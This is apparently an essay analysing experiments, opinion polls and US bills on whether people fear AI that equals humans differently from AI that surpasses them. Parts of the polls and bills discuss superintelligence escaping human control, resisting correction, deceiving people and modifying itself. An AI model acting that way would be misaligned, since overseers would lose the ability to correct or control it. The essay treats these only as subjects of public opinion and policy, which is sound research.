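A machine does not need a body to have this effect. Grundke repeated the experiment online with 589 people and an AI with no physical form. Those who thought the AI had done most of the work rated the threat to their status at 2.96, compared with 2.39 for the others. A human-like appearance may therefore matter when people judge robots without interacting with them, but people who have just lost to a machine can feel threatened even if it doesn't look human.

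People who felt more threatened were also more willing to use the machine again, the opposite of what Grundke had predicted. The correlation was 0.22 in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. In the second, Grundke also asked how useful the AI was, and usefulness had a correlation of 0.68 with willingness to use the AI and 0.26 with feeling threatened by it. Among people who found the AI equally useful, the correlation between threat and willingness therefore falls to about 0.13. A good machine, like a talented new colleague, may seem both threatening and worth having, which would explain most of the unexpected result.

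Willingness to use a machine is not evidence that a person feels safe with it. People may use AI at work because they would fall behind without it, yet still vote against public money for more of it.

Some people may feel more threatened by defeat by a machine than others. *Better than Us* (2022) proposes that this depends on whether they think traits such as intelligence can change. In its experiment, participants watched a robot beat human contestants in a general knowledge quiz. Grundke asked participants whether people can change their mental abilities, and found that their answers made no difference to how willing they were to use an AI that had outperformed them.

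Unlike the experiments above, *Who's Better?* (Yaar and Erel, 2025) included a group that met a machine exactly as good as a human. In the study, 66 students walked around ten cardboard cubes outdoors and counted certain symbols, while a robot dog searched the same cubes for different symbols. A hidden researcher controlled the dog remotely so that it finished before the student, at the same time or after, with 22 students in each group. The students believed the dog was acting on its own.

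Afterwards, the students who had lost to the dog reported lower self-esteem than those who had tied with it or beaten it. Those who had tied felt no worse about themselves than those who had won. Which group a student was in accounted for about 31% of the variation in self-esteem, a very large effect for such a trivial task. The students who lost also counted less accurately than those who won, although Grundke had found no effect of losing on performance.

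In interviews, many of the students who had tied with the dog described a sense of partnership with it. Some were surprised that it had not won, and one said, "I thought it would be better than me." Yaar and Erel suggest that people expect robots to be superior and that a tie therefore feels like an achievement. In an earlier experiment they describe, a robot searched in an obviously inefficient way, but most people still thought it had done better than they had.

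If most people start with that expectation, hearing that a robot is only as good as a human may be reassuring. A machine's actual ability would matter less than whether it did better or worse than people expected. This is another reason to interpret the film experiment cautiously, because viewers who heard no comparison may have supplied their own.

The experiment with the dog is the only one of these that compares inferior, equal and superior machines, but it is limited evidence about the two fears. The groups were small, the task didn't require much intelligence, and nobody could mistake a robot dog for a person. Yaar and Erel measured how the students felt about themselves, not whether they thought robots threatened human jobs or human uniqueness. A student could feel content after drawing with the dog and still think that humanity had become less special.

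### Does each threat have its own threshold?

In the film experiment, hearing that robots outperform humans raised realistic threat and identity threat from the android by almost the same amount. Realistic threat rose by 0.40 standard deviations and identity threat by 0.43. Dividing each increase by the standard deviation, a measure of the spread of individual scores, makes the comparison fair because identity scores varied more from person to person than realistic ones. If realistic threat came from machines surpassing us and identity threat from machines matching us, realistic threat should have risen more.

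Human-like looks should have done the reverse and raised identity threat more than realistic threat. They clearly raised both. Among people who heard that robots were superior, those who saw the android scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on identity threat and 0.50 higher on realistic threat than those who saw the humanoid. The difference between those figures is in the predicted direction but too small to mean much.

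Other experiments had similar results. Ferrari and colleagues' four statements included fears about control and evil uses as well as about the value of human life. They report that answers followed a similar pattern for each, so a robot that only looked like a person also made people worry more that machines would take control. In the experiment by Złotowski and colleagues, independence also raised both threats.

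A defender of the pairing could reasonably reply that a machine must equal us before it can surpass us. Identity threat could therefore rise when a machine reaches our level and stay high afterwards, while realistic threat keeps rising as the machine improves. If viewers in the comparison groups imagined clumsy robots, the claim of superiority would have moved the imagined robot from below our level to above it, which would explain why both threats rose.

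This version of the pairing is consistent with the evidence so far, but there are reasons to doubt it. The pilot ratings suggest that viewers did not imagine clumsy robots. It is also unclear why identity threat should stop rising once a machine is our equal. Many people are proud that humans are the cleverest beings they know of. A machine that only matches us leaves some of that pride intact, because nothing is cleverer than we are, but a machine that beats us removes it. The students who tied with the robot dog felt fine and those who lost to it did not, which fits this account better than the idea that equality causes the threat.

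People probably do not have one fear of machines that equal us and a separate fear of machines that surpass us. When they find a machine more threatening, they usually see it as a greater threat to both their interests and their identity. A machine can have this effect by looking human, acting independently or beating someone in person. The evidence that being surpassed hurts people's sense of who they are is at least as good as the evidence that being equalled does. In these experiments, the fear specific to machines that equal us is mostly a dislike of machines that could pass for people.

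A better experiment would tell each participant that a robot was worse than humans, equal to them or better, show them either an android or a humanoid, and measure both threats. Each of the six groups would need about 100 people, or 600 in all, to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between any two of them. Testing physical and mental skills separately would double the total to 1,200, still fewer than Pauketat and colleagues recruited for their largest experiment. Showing that a robot's looks change the effect of its ability would take even more people. The researchers would also need to ask participants how good they had expected the robot to be.

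Even then, a single measurement might miss how people adapt. As with the AI effect, someone who feels less special just after watching a film about a clever robot may decide a week later that cleverness was never what made humans special, and so become less afraid even though the machine hasn't changed.

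## What surveys show about the two fears

Opinion polls are a better guide than psychology experiments to what the public thinks on an ordinary day, because respondents have not just watched a film about clever robots or lost a contest to one. Polls also reach many people who would never volunteer for an experiment. If people have two separate fears, a good survey should find some who object to machines that equal us but not to machines that surpass us, and others who feel the reverse. Pollsters have asked Americans about thinking machines since at least 1963, but hardly any have asked questions that could find such people. The existing answers suggest that the same people tend to worry about jobs, human worth and loss of control.

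### A tool or a thinking machine

In May 1963 interviewers asked a cross-section of 3,000 Americans what they thought of computers. Robert Lee described the results in the trade magazine Datamation in 1966. He noted that few people had ever seen a computer and that most of what they knew came from newspapers and television. Respondents called computers "amazing" and "fantastic" and were eager to find out how they worked. Lee wrote that they also had a dim awareness that "man's position in this world is no longer the same". The magazine's summary linked the public's unease to the computer's supposed ability to think.

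In a fuller analysis in 1970, Lee found two attitudes toward computers. According to Morrison's *A survey of attitudes toward computers* (1983), the first was that they were "beneficial tools of mankind" and the second that they were "awesome thinking machines". Noble and O'Connor (1986) add in *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* that people with the second attitude saw the computer as a relatively autonomous entity. They also report that the two attitudes were independent, so someone who thought computers were useful was about as likely as anyone else to find them awesome.

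The two attitudes don't separate fear of a machine that equals us from fear of one that surpasses us. An "awesome thinking machine" could think as well as we do or better, so people with either fear would have held the second attitude.

In 1984, when an Australian university library introduced a computer catalogue, Noble and O'Connor reused some of Lee's statements along with others from a later study. Of their 15 statements about technology, one is clearly about machines surpassing people: "These machines can make important decisions better than people." None is about a computer thinking as well as a person. The closest describes computers as having "their own minds, which the user is powerless to alter", which combines the idea that computers have minds with the idea that they are out of control.

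The 271 library users whose answers counted mostly rejected both statements. Noble and O'Connor then looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer alike, and found one group expressing distrust of computers and another expressing enthusiasm. The table shows how strongly each statement is linked to each group, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Statement | Link with distrust | Link with enthusiasm |
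|---|---|---|
| Machines can make important decisions better than people | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Computers have their own minds, which the user is powerless to alter | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| With these machines, the individual will not count for much | 0.61 | −0.34 |

Belief that computers make better decisions had equally weak correlations with distrust and enthusiasm, while belief that they have minds of their own correlated only with distrust. This fits the later experiments in which independence made AI seem more harmful. However, the respondents volunteered to answer questions at a library terminal, so they are unlikely to be typical of the public.

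In the early 1970s, few people thought of a computer as any kind of mind. The Government of Canada (1972) published a survey in which 60% of respondents saw the computer as an efficient mathematical machine and 16% saw it as an intelligent one.

Morrison repeated Lee's study with students in Australia and found them more worried than the Americans Lee had surveyed. According to Noble and O'Connor, the most prominent attitude changed from a belief that computers are useful to a negative attitude that combined fears about job losses, dehumanisation, unreliable machines and the power of computers over people's lives. If threats to people's interests and threats to their identity caused separate fears, these worries should have formed at least two groups.

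### As good as humans, or out of control

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society*, asked the Swedish public about both kinds of machine. They invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to answer online or on paper between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. One question was whether AI development would produce "computers or robots that can perform all types of jobs as well as humans". Another was whether it would lead to "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control". Respondents said whether they expected each outcome and, if they did, when.

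| When respondents expected it | Machines that do all jobs as well as humans | Superintelligent machines beyond human control |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 13.1% | 9.5% |
| In 11 to 20 years | 9.8% | 13.7% |
| In more than 20 years | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Never | 71.6% | 66.1% |

In total, 28.4% of respondents expected machines that equal us at every job and 33.9% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. At least one respondent in twenty must therefore have expected the second but not the first. These answers can be consistent. A superintelligence should be able to do most jobs at least as well as a person, but "all types of jobs" includes plumbing and nursing, and a machine could escape control without being any good at either.

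AI researchers' answers also depend heavily on whether the question mentions jobs. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. When the question was about automating all occupations, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

The Swedish questions cannot show whether people find superior machines more alarming than equal ones, because the second question adds loss of control. Suppose half of all Swedes expect superintelligence, and two-thirds of those think it will escape control. About 33% will then say yes to the second question, even though many others expect a superintelligence that humans could control. The same share will say yes if only a third of Swedes expect superintelligence and all of them think it will escape.

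The first question has the opposite problem, because it mentions no harm. Fors Connolly and colleagues considered machines that do every job as well as humans to be neither good nor bad, and left the question out when they grouped people by their hopes and fears. Anyone comparing the two answers is therefore comparing a neutral event with a disaster. Both questions are also about what people expect, and someone can expect a machine without fearing it.

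A fair pair of questions would differ only in whether the machine does mental work "as well as humans" or "far better than humans". Each would ask how worried the respondent is, and a separate question would ask about control. If each version went to a random half of the sample, researchers would need about 3,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. They would need fewer if everyone answered both versions, but people who see both may feel they ought to be more worried about the more capable machine.

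The Swedish survey is more useful for finding out whether different worries go together. Fors Connolly and colleagues looked for groups of people with similar answers to the other five questions, and found three. The percentages in the table are the chances that someone in each group expects each outcome.

| Group | Share of respondents | Very large rise in unemployment | Very large deterioration of democracy | Uncontrollable superintelligence |
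|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 47% | 21% | 14% | 11% |
| Ambivalent | 42% | 70% | 69% | 65% |

The third group, 11% of respondents, expected little from AI of any kind, good or bad. No large group feared for jobs but not for human control, or the other way round. People who expected both kinds of advanced machine tended to expect them at similar times (a correlation of 0.70).

The survey answers look more like one general worry than two separate fears. However, some people may agree with almost any gloomy prediction, and yes-or-no questions cannot show how strongly they feel about each one. Worry about unemployment is also an imperfect measure of the fear of machines that equal us, since machines that surpass us could take jobs too.

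### Expert-level and superhuman AI

From 29 September to 5 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the call to prohibit superintelligence, asked 2,000 American adults separately about "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe.

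Many Americans were nearly as wary of AI that matches human experts as of AI that surpasses us. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that a majority in its survey also wanted developers either never to build expert-level AI or to wait for the same confirmation of safety. Just under one in ten were "bought in" to expert-level AI. The institute asks for less in its public statement than many of these respondents wanted, because the statement covers only superintelligence.

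But a demand for proof of safety is weak evidence of which machine people fear more, because few people would want a company to build any powerful machine that might be unsafe, whether a power station or an AI. The answer "never" is stronger evidence because it rules out even a machine that experts have confirmed to be safe. The 30% who chose it for superhuman AI may not trust any such confirmation. They may also object to being surpassed by a machine that does them no harm, as Turing thought people would.

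The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, runs another series of surveys, AIMS, on public attitudes to AI and its possible sentience. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* finds clear support among Americans for slowing AI development. A slowdown would delay both machines that equal us and machines that surpass us, so people with either fear have reason to support it.

### Robots as doctors, carers and teachers

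When surveys cover robots with bodies, respondents usually have to imagine one in a human role. In May 2024, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen asked 1,330 American adults how concerned they were about eight possible results of AI (*Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, 2025). In one, the respondent's health care provider was an AI robot that recommended treatment for cancer. In another, robots that looked like furry kittens taught small children to read, and the children came to prefer talking to the robots.

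Thirty-two percent of people were very or extremely concerned about a robot doctor, and fewer than 30% about robots caring for the elderly. But about 58% were very or extremely concerned about realistic fake photos and audio in an election, and just over half about AI phone calls and messages that trick people into giving away personal information.

The two greatest worries were both about people using AI to deceive others. Such fakes work because a machine can imitate a person well enough to pass for one, which is one reason people fear machines that equal us. The robot doctor and carer equal us in a different sense, by openly taking over a human role, and fewer people minded them. Similarly, in the experiments, robots that could pass for human disturbed people more than robots that were plainly machines. Palm and colleagues did not ask about a robot that was a better doctor than any human,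 so their results cannot show whether superiority would have made the robot more or less welcome.

*Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence* examined how comfortable people are with particular uses of AI and how capable they think it is. People gave higher ratings to AI that handles huge amounts of data than to AI that makes complex human judgments. This may hint at a fear of being equaled, since computers have long surpassed us at handling data, while people like to think of judgment as their own. But patients may dislike a machine's judgment because they expect it to be poor, rather than out of either fear.

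Findings conflict on whether age matters. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Liang and Lee in which older Americans were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, and a 2023 study in which age made no significant difference to how people saw AI's future. Liang and Lee measured fear of robots and AI together, so their results cannot show whether it matters that a machine has a body.

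For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as the ability to perceive things, and to feel pleasure or pain, from a viewpoint of one's own. Among the public, 59% agreed that AI with this ability would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14% disagreed. Among researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed.

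In experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, by contrast, people saw AI with feelings as no more harmful than AI without them when they read about its independence separately. Respondents to Dreksler and colleagues' survey may have assumed that a machine with feelings would also have its own goals.

Most of the public also thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books, but most researchers did not. A pollster who asks about a machine that does every job as well as humans may therefore make many people think of a machine with feelings, even though the question is only about its performance. If they say they are afraid, they may be reacting to the idea that it has feelings.

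A smaller, older study from South Africa, Raffray's *Anthropocentrism and Anthropomorphism towards Computers* (1997), had a similar result. People who thought computers had more human abilities and characteristics, such as self-awareness and feelings, tended to have less favourable attitudes to them. This correlation could also arise if people who already dislike them are readier to imagine that computers have minds.

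### The polls of autumn 2026

After AI researchers and executives warned in September 2026 that machines might soon be impossible to control, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate risk.

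Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September and had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

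When Quinnipiac also asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. People who feared both had to choose one, so the share who feared autonomous AI could be higher than 33%. Between 16 and 18 September, CBS and YouGov asked 2,051 adults about the two dangers. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026), most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others.

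On this point most of the public agrees with critics such as Winfield, who think that how people use machines matters more than whether the machines surpass us. But the choice between misuse and autonomy differs from the choice between the two fears, because a criminal could use a superintelligence, and an agent less clever than a person could do harm on its own.

Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over the four days to 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. Some 55% thought a slowdown in AI development would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad.

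A poll by the Associated Press-NORC research centre found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 8 October 2026). About 80% considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. If each figure was 80%, at least 60% must have said both.

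Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old lorry driver from Minnesota quoted in Fortune, had both worries. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving lorries, but he also brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". The CBS/YouGov poll suggests that he is fairly typical, since people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Under-30s in the AP-NORC poll were more concerned than people aged 60 or over, the opposite of what Liang and Lee found.

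The September warnings seem to have changed people's general view of AI surprisingly little. In a February survey by Pew Research Center, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), almost the same share as in October. Quinnipiac found in September that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, 2026). Most Americans who distrusted AI had apparently made up their minds before Coxon resigned, perhaps because of jobs. In the March poll of 1,397 adults, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities and 7% expected it to increase them.

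None of these results shows whether people were thinking of machines that equal us or machines that surpass us. The questions about survival and control refer to AI, AI systems or AI agents without describing how capable they are. Someone who fears for human survival probably has a superior machine in mind, but could also be thinking of many ordinary agents that break into power stations. The questions about jobs leave it unclear whether the machine is better than the worker or merely cheaper.

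People who fear for human distinctiveness had even less chance to say so in these surveys. The closest question is in a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), where 59.4% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". Some may have meant the boundary between human and machine, but others may have meant limits on privacy, weapons or genetic engineering.

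### How wording and sponsors change the results

In the Politico poll, 17% of Americans think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 37% see at least a significant risk, and 63% see at least a moderate one, so a headline could have used any of the three figures. Even the highest is below Quinnipiac's 73%. But it is easier to be somewhat concerned that AI "could" threaten survival than to believe there is a moderate risk that it will destroy humanity, so the two results may describe the same opinions.

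Fewer people support drastic measures when they can choose milder ones. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue unabated. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% chose to slow down.

Something similar may explain the different results on superintelligence. In an earlier YouGov poll of 1,118 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank, 63% wanted regulation to prevent superintelligent AI, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. That is twice the share who chose "never" in the Future of Life Institute's survey, but almost the same as the share who chose either "never" or "only once it is safe". Many people who seem to support a permanent ban might therefore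 accept superintelligent AI if they believed it was safe. Opinions may also have changed between the two surveys, which took place in different years.

Public opinion also depends on who would have to act. Dreksler and colleagues found that 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, while 31% disagreed. When the statement was about a government ban, the figures were reversed. Some people evidently oppose building such AI but also oppose a government ban on it.

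A "not sure" option can change a comparison over time. Pew offered one in February, and 16% of people chose it. In the AP-NORC poll in October, nearly everyone said that AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. Among people with a definite view, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was 75% in February and 65% in October. YouGov (2026) put the share at 71% in May. Concern therefore seems to have fallen between February and October if people who were unsure are excluded, and to have stayed about the same if they are included.

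Results can also differ because pollsters find people in different ways. AP-NORC (2026) took its July sample from AmeriSpeak, a panel whose members NORC recruits at random. Palm and colleagues used a commercial panel and matched its members to the census by age, sex, education, region and race. Matching corrects for having too few old people, for example, but not for having too many people who enjoy answering questions on a computer. Such people may be less afraid of AI than others of the same age. Random invitations don't fully solve the problem, since three-quarters of the Swedes who received one did not complete the survey.

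A sponsor can also influence a survey's results without changing anyone's answer, by choosing what to ask and how to describe the results. The Future of Life Institute released its survey together with its statement against superintelligence. Hardin quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure apparently comes from subtracting the 5% who supported the current pace of fast, unregulated development. The other 95% include anyone who wanted a little more regulation or had no opinion, so they may not all oppose a race. Transformer, which reported the results, disclosed that its publisher receives money from the institute.

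But Quinnipiac, which has no campaign to promote, also found the public cautious, with 86% of Americans saying they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Sponsorship is a bigger problem when comparing attitudes toward equal and superior machines, because the institute's survey is the only one of these American polls that asked about both.

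People who write future surveys will have to be especially careful with the word "superintelligence". Some Americans will take it to mean a machine that far surpasses us, and others may take it to mean any AI, as their government now does.

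## How laws and official language draw the line

A lawmaker who wants to ban superintelligence has to define it, whereas a person answering a survey can leave the term vague. The choice between "match" and "exceed" in a legal definition may determine whether a company can sell a product or has to destroy it. Two bills in the US Congress treat superintelligence as a very high level of ability, while a presidential order applies the word to every AI system, even modest ones.

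### A definition written for testing

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, also known by its number, S. 2938. Under the bill, an AI counts as "artificial superintelligence" if it has three traits, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

1. It can work on its own for long stretches towards broad objectives.
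2. It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It may be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control.

S. 2938 requires all three traits, so a machine that equals us at most mental work is not automatically a superintelligence. It would also need the first and third traits, which a machine that waited for instructions and could not alter itself would lack. A machine with all three would meet the definition even if it were no cleverer than people.

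This makes little practical difference, because S. 2938 would not ban superintelligence. The bill would apply to companies whose AI took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, whatever the AI can do. Such a company would have to let the Department of Energy test the system, and hand over its code and training data on request. A company that refused could not release the system and would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also advise Congress on how to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, with nationalisation as one option.

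Hawley and Blumenthal want the testing programme in place while AI is still advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains", so they treat the approach to equality as dangerous enough to need watching. The harms they list reflect both fears. They include loss of control and a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets", which even a machine that only equals us could cause.

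### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a much tougher bill on 3 September 2026, which would bar anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

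Sanders and Casar probably borrowed the first half of this definition from S. 2938, because the wording is so close, down to the phrase about systems that someone could easily modify. But they left out the other two traits and attached a ban. Under their summary, a system would be illegal just for meeting the "match or exceed" condition, which in S. 2938 only helps to describe something for officials to study. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this means a court or regulator would force them to dissolve.

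Sanders and Casar described the ban inconsistently even on the first day. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders' office also dated 3 September, describes the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence". MeriTalk reported both wordings in consecutive paragraphs without remarking on the difference. The public could not check which wording matched the bill, because the two lawmakers had not yet released the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

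They introduced the bill on 23 September. The accompanying announcement, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, defines superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or one that could destroy or disempower humanity. The Associated Press, which received the bill before other outlets, also used the word "exceeds" in its report of the definition, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

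The definition narrowed in two ways in under three weeks. A machine now has to beat people, not just equal them, and it has to do so in most domains rather than "a broad range" of them. Sanders and Casar did not explain the change in their announcement. They had already said "surpass" in the first press release, so they may have been correcting a loosely written summary rather than changing their minds.

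### One system under each wording

An AI might do most mental work about as well as a good professional, but no better. It might draft contracts like a competent lawyer, read scans like a competent radiologist and write software like a competent programmer. Under S. 2938, its maker could sell it after taking part in the testing programme. Under the ban, its legality would depend on whether the wording covers AI that equals humans or only AI that surpasses them, and on which humans it is compared with. None of the published definitions specifies which humans those are.

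| If "human" performance means that of | "Match or exceed" | "Exceeds" |
|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | Banned | Banned |
| A good professional in each field | Banned | Allowed |
| The best person in each field | Allowed | Allowed |

The change of verb matters only in the middle row. A typical adult can't read a scan or draft a contract, so a system that does both competently far exceeds typical adults, and either "exceeds" or "match or exceed" would ban it. If the standard is the best radiologist and the best lawyer alive, neither wording would ban it. A court would have to choose a row, and that choice could matter more than Sanders and Casar's edit.

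A prosecutor could also argue that the system "exceeds" human performance across most domains because no single person has its range of skills. The defence would answer that the law compares performance field by field.

The change from "a broad range" to "most" could matter as much as the verb. Suppose there are 100 kinds of mental work, and an AI beats professionals at 40 of them and is useless at the rest. Forty is arguably a broad range but not most, so the first wording could ban the AI and the second would not. Today's models are uneven in this way, and some researchers already consider them AGI. Under the first wording, a strict regulator could have tried to ban products that millions of people were using.

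Testers would also struggle to tell equality from slight superiority. Suppose good professionals average 80% on a very long test, and an AI answers 400 of the questions and gets 82% right. Its score could be off by about two points either way because of which questions came up, so testers could not be confident that it exceeds the professionals. Asking 1,600 questions would halve the uncertainty and make the result fairly convincing, but only for one field. The phrase "match or exceed" only moves the problem to lower scores, such as 78%, where testers would have to decide whether the AI matches the professionals.

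Even if the system escaped the permanent ban, its maker would not be free to sell it. Sanders and Casar also want to pause the development of all advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules, and then to require federal approval before companies deploy it. The verb therefore determines whether a system in the middle row would be banned permanently or face a long wait for permission.

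Another clause of the bill might still ban a machine that only equals human professionals. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a prohibition on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to modify its own functions. A machine as good as a competent programmer could probably modify software like its own, and one as good as a competent negotiator could probably deceive people. Unless the bill defines these capacities narrowly, most machines that equalled professionals in every field would have at least one of them.

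The precursor clause and the clause about disempowering humanity do not compare machines with people. They could cover a group of agents that was very good at breaking into computers but poor at everything else, which a law about "most domains" would miss. Critics who deny that ability has a single scale should prefer these clauses, although someone would still have to test for each capacity.

### Whether a ban should cover equals

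One objection to the first wording is that it covered AGI but called it superintelligence. A voter who supported a ban on machines beyond human control might be surprised that it also applied to a machine as good as the family doctor. The October 2025 call for a prohibition, by contrast, was about machines that outperform everyone. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Those are harder to reconcile with a ban on every system that equals a good medical researcher.

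There is still a reasonable case for drawing the line at equality. A law that applies only to machines that exceed us takes effect after someone has built one. If that machine could resist correction, the law would come too late, because the new department could hardly "supervise the destruction" of a machine that could prevent it. Lawmakers who fear superior machines therefore have a reason to stop developers well before they build one. Equality is a natural place to stop because a machine that equals AI researchers could do their work, and thousands of copies could do a great deal of it. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar said the bill was aimed at this process, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

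But this argument supports banning machines that design their successors, as the bill apparently does, rather than every machine that equals people. A law could do that and still allow a machine radiologist. Drawing the line at machines that match people in all mental work makes more sense for someone who also wants to protect jobs, since it would keep out machines just good enough to replace people. In September, Sanders and Casar spoke of machines that humans cannot control and did not defend the ban as a way to protect jobs.

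The bill is unlikely to pass soon with Republicans in control of Congress. Some employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's safety group, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the two lawmakers with taking the danger seriously but did not endorse the ban, and called for something "more measured".

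Campaigners want similar bans elsewhere. In Britain, a lawmaker arguing for a ban called superintelligent AI a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That speech was also about control, and the machine's superiority mattered only because it would make control impossible.

S. 2938 and the published definitions in the Sanders–Casar bill do not mention a machine's looks or whether it can pass for a person, which is what people in experiments most disliked about machines that equal us. The bills cover deception as a way for a machine to escape control, but not as a harm to the person it deceives.

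### The government renames AI

President Trump was widening the meaning of superintelligence while Sanders and Casar were trying to narrow it. On 22 September, the day before they introduced their bill, he told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made intelligence sound fake and that American documents would use "super intelligence" from then on. He also promised to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Casar responded that experts were warning it could kill countless people, "but Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it".

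Casar meant machines that no one could control, while Trump seems to have meant the AI industry as a whole. Common Dreams concluded from Trump's remarks that he did not know the word already had a specific meaning. Someone who heard only the exchange could reasonably have believed that the president had endorsed building machines that surpass humanity.

Trump then let his followers on Truth Social, his social network, choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. Of more than 50,000 votes, 65% went to "super" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). On 29 September he signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The order's text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence"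 or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Agencies do not have to change old regulations, contracts or grants.

The order's stated reason for the new name is that today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk adds that "artificial intelligence" implies mere imitation. The administration is in effect arguing that the technology has gone beyond copying people. It presents the prospect of being surpassed, which Turing expected to humble us, as a reason for pride. It also describes AI as amplifying human ingenuity, which suggests a tool rather than a rival.

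Hindustan Times gives a less lofty motive for the new name, which is to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes two critics of the name. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, dismissed it as "just marketing" and said that developers have every interest in calling their products super. Simon Coghlan, who lectures on digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, objected that it exaggerates what AI can do now.

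Coghlan's objection applies more strongly to simple programs than to the best models, and the order covers both. The order takes its definition of AI from an existing federal law, which includes any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives set by humans. The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so it includes a program that recommends films and a chess program that loses to beginners. Every system that meets the definition is now officially Super Intelligence, even if it does not match a human at anything.

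The order changes very little in law. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order amends no statute, puts no obligations on private companies and contains no penalties. Trump went further on 8 October, posting that the White House considers anyone who still says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but he threatened no punishment.

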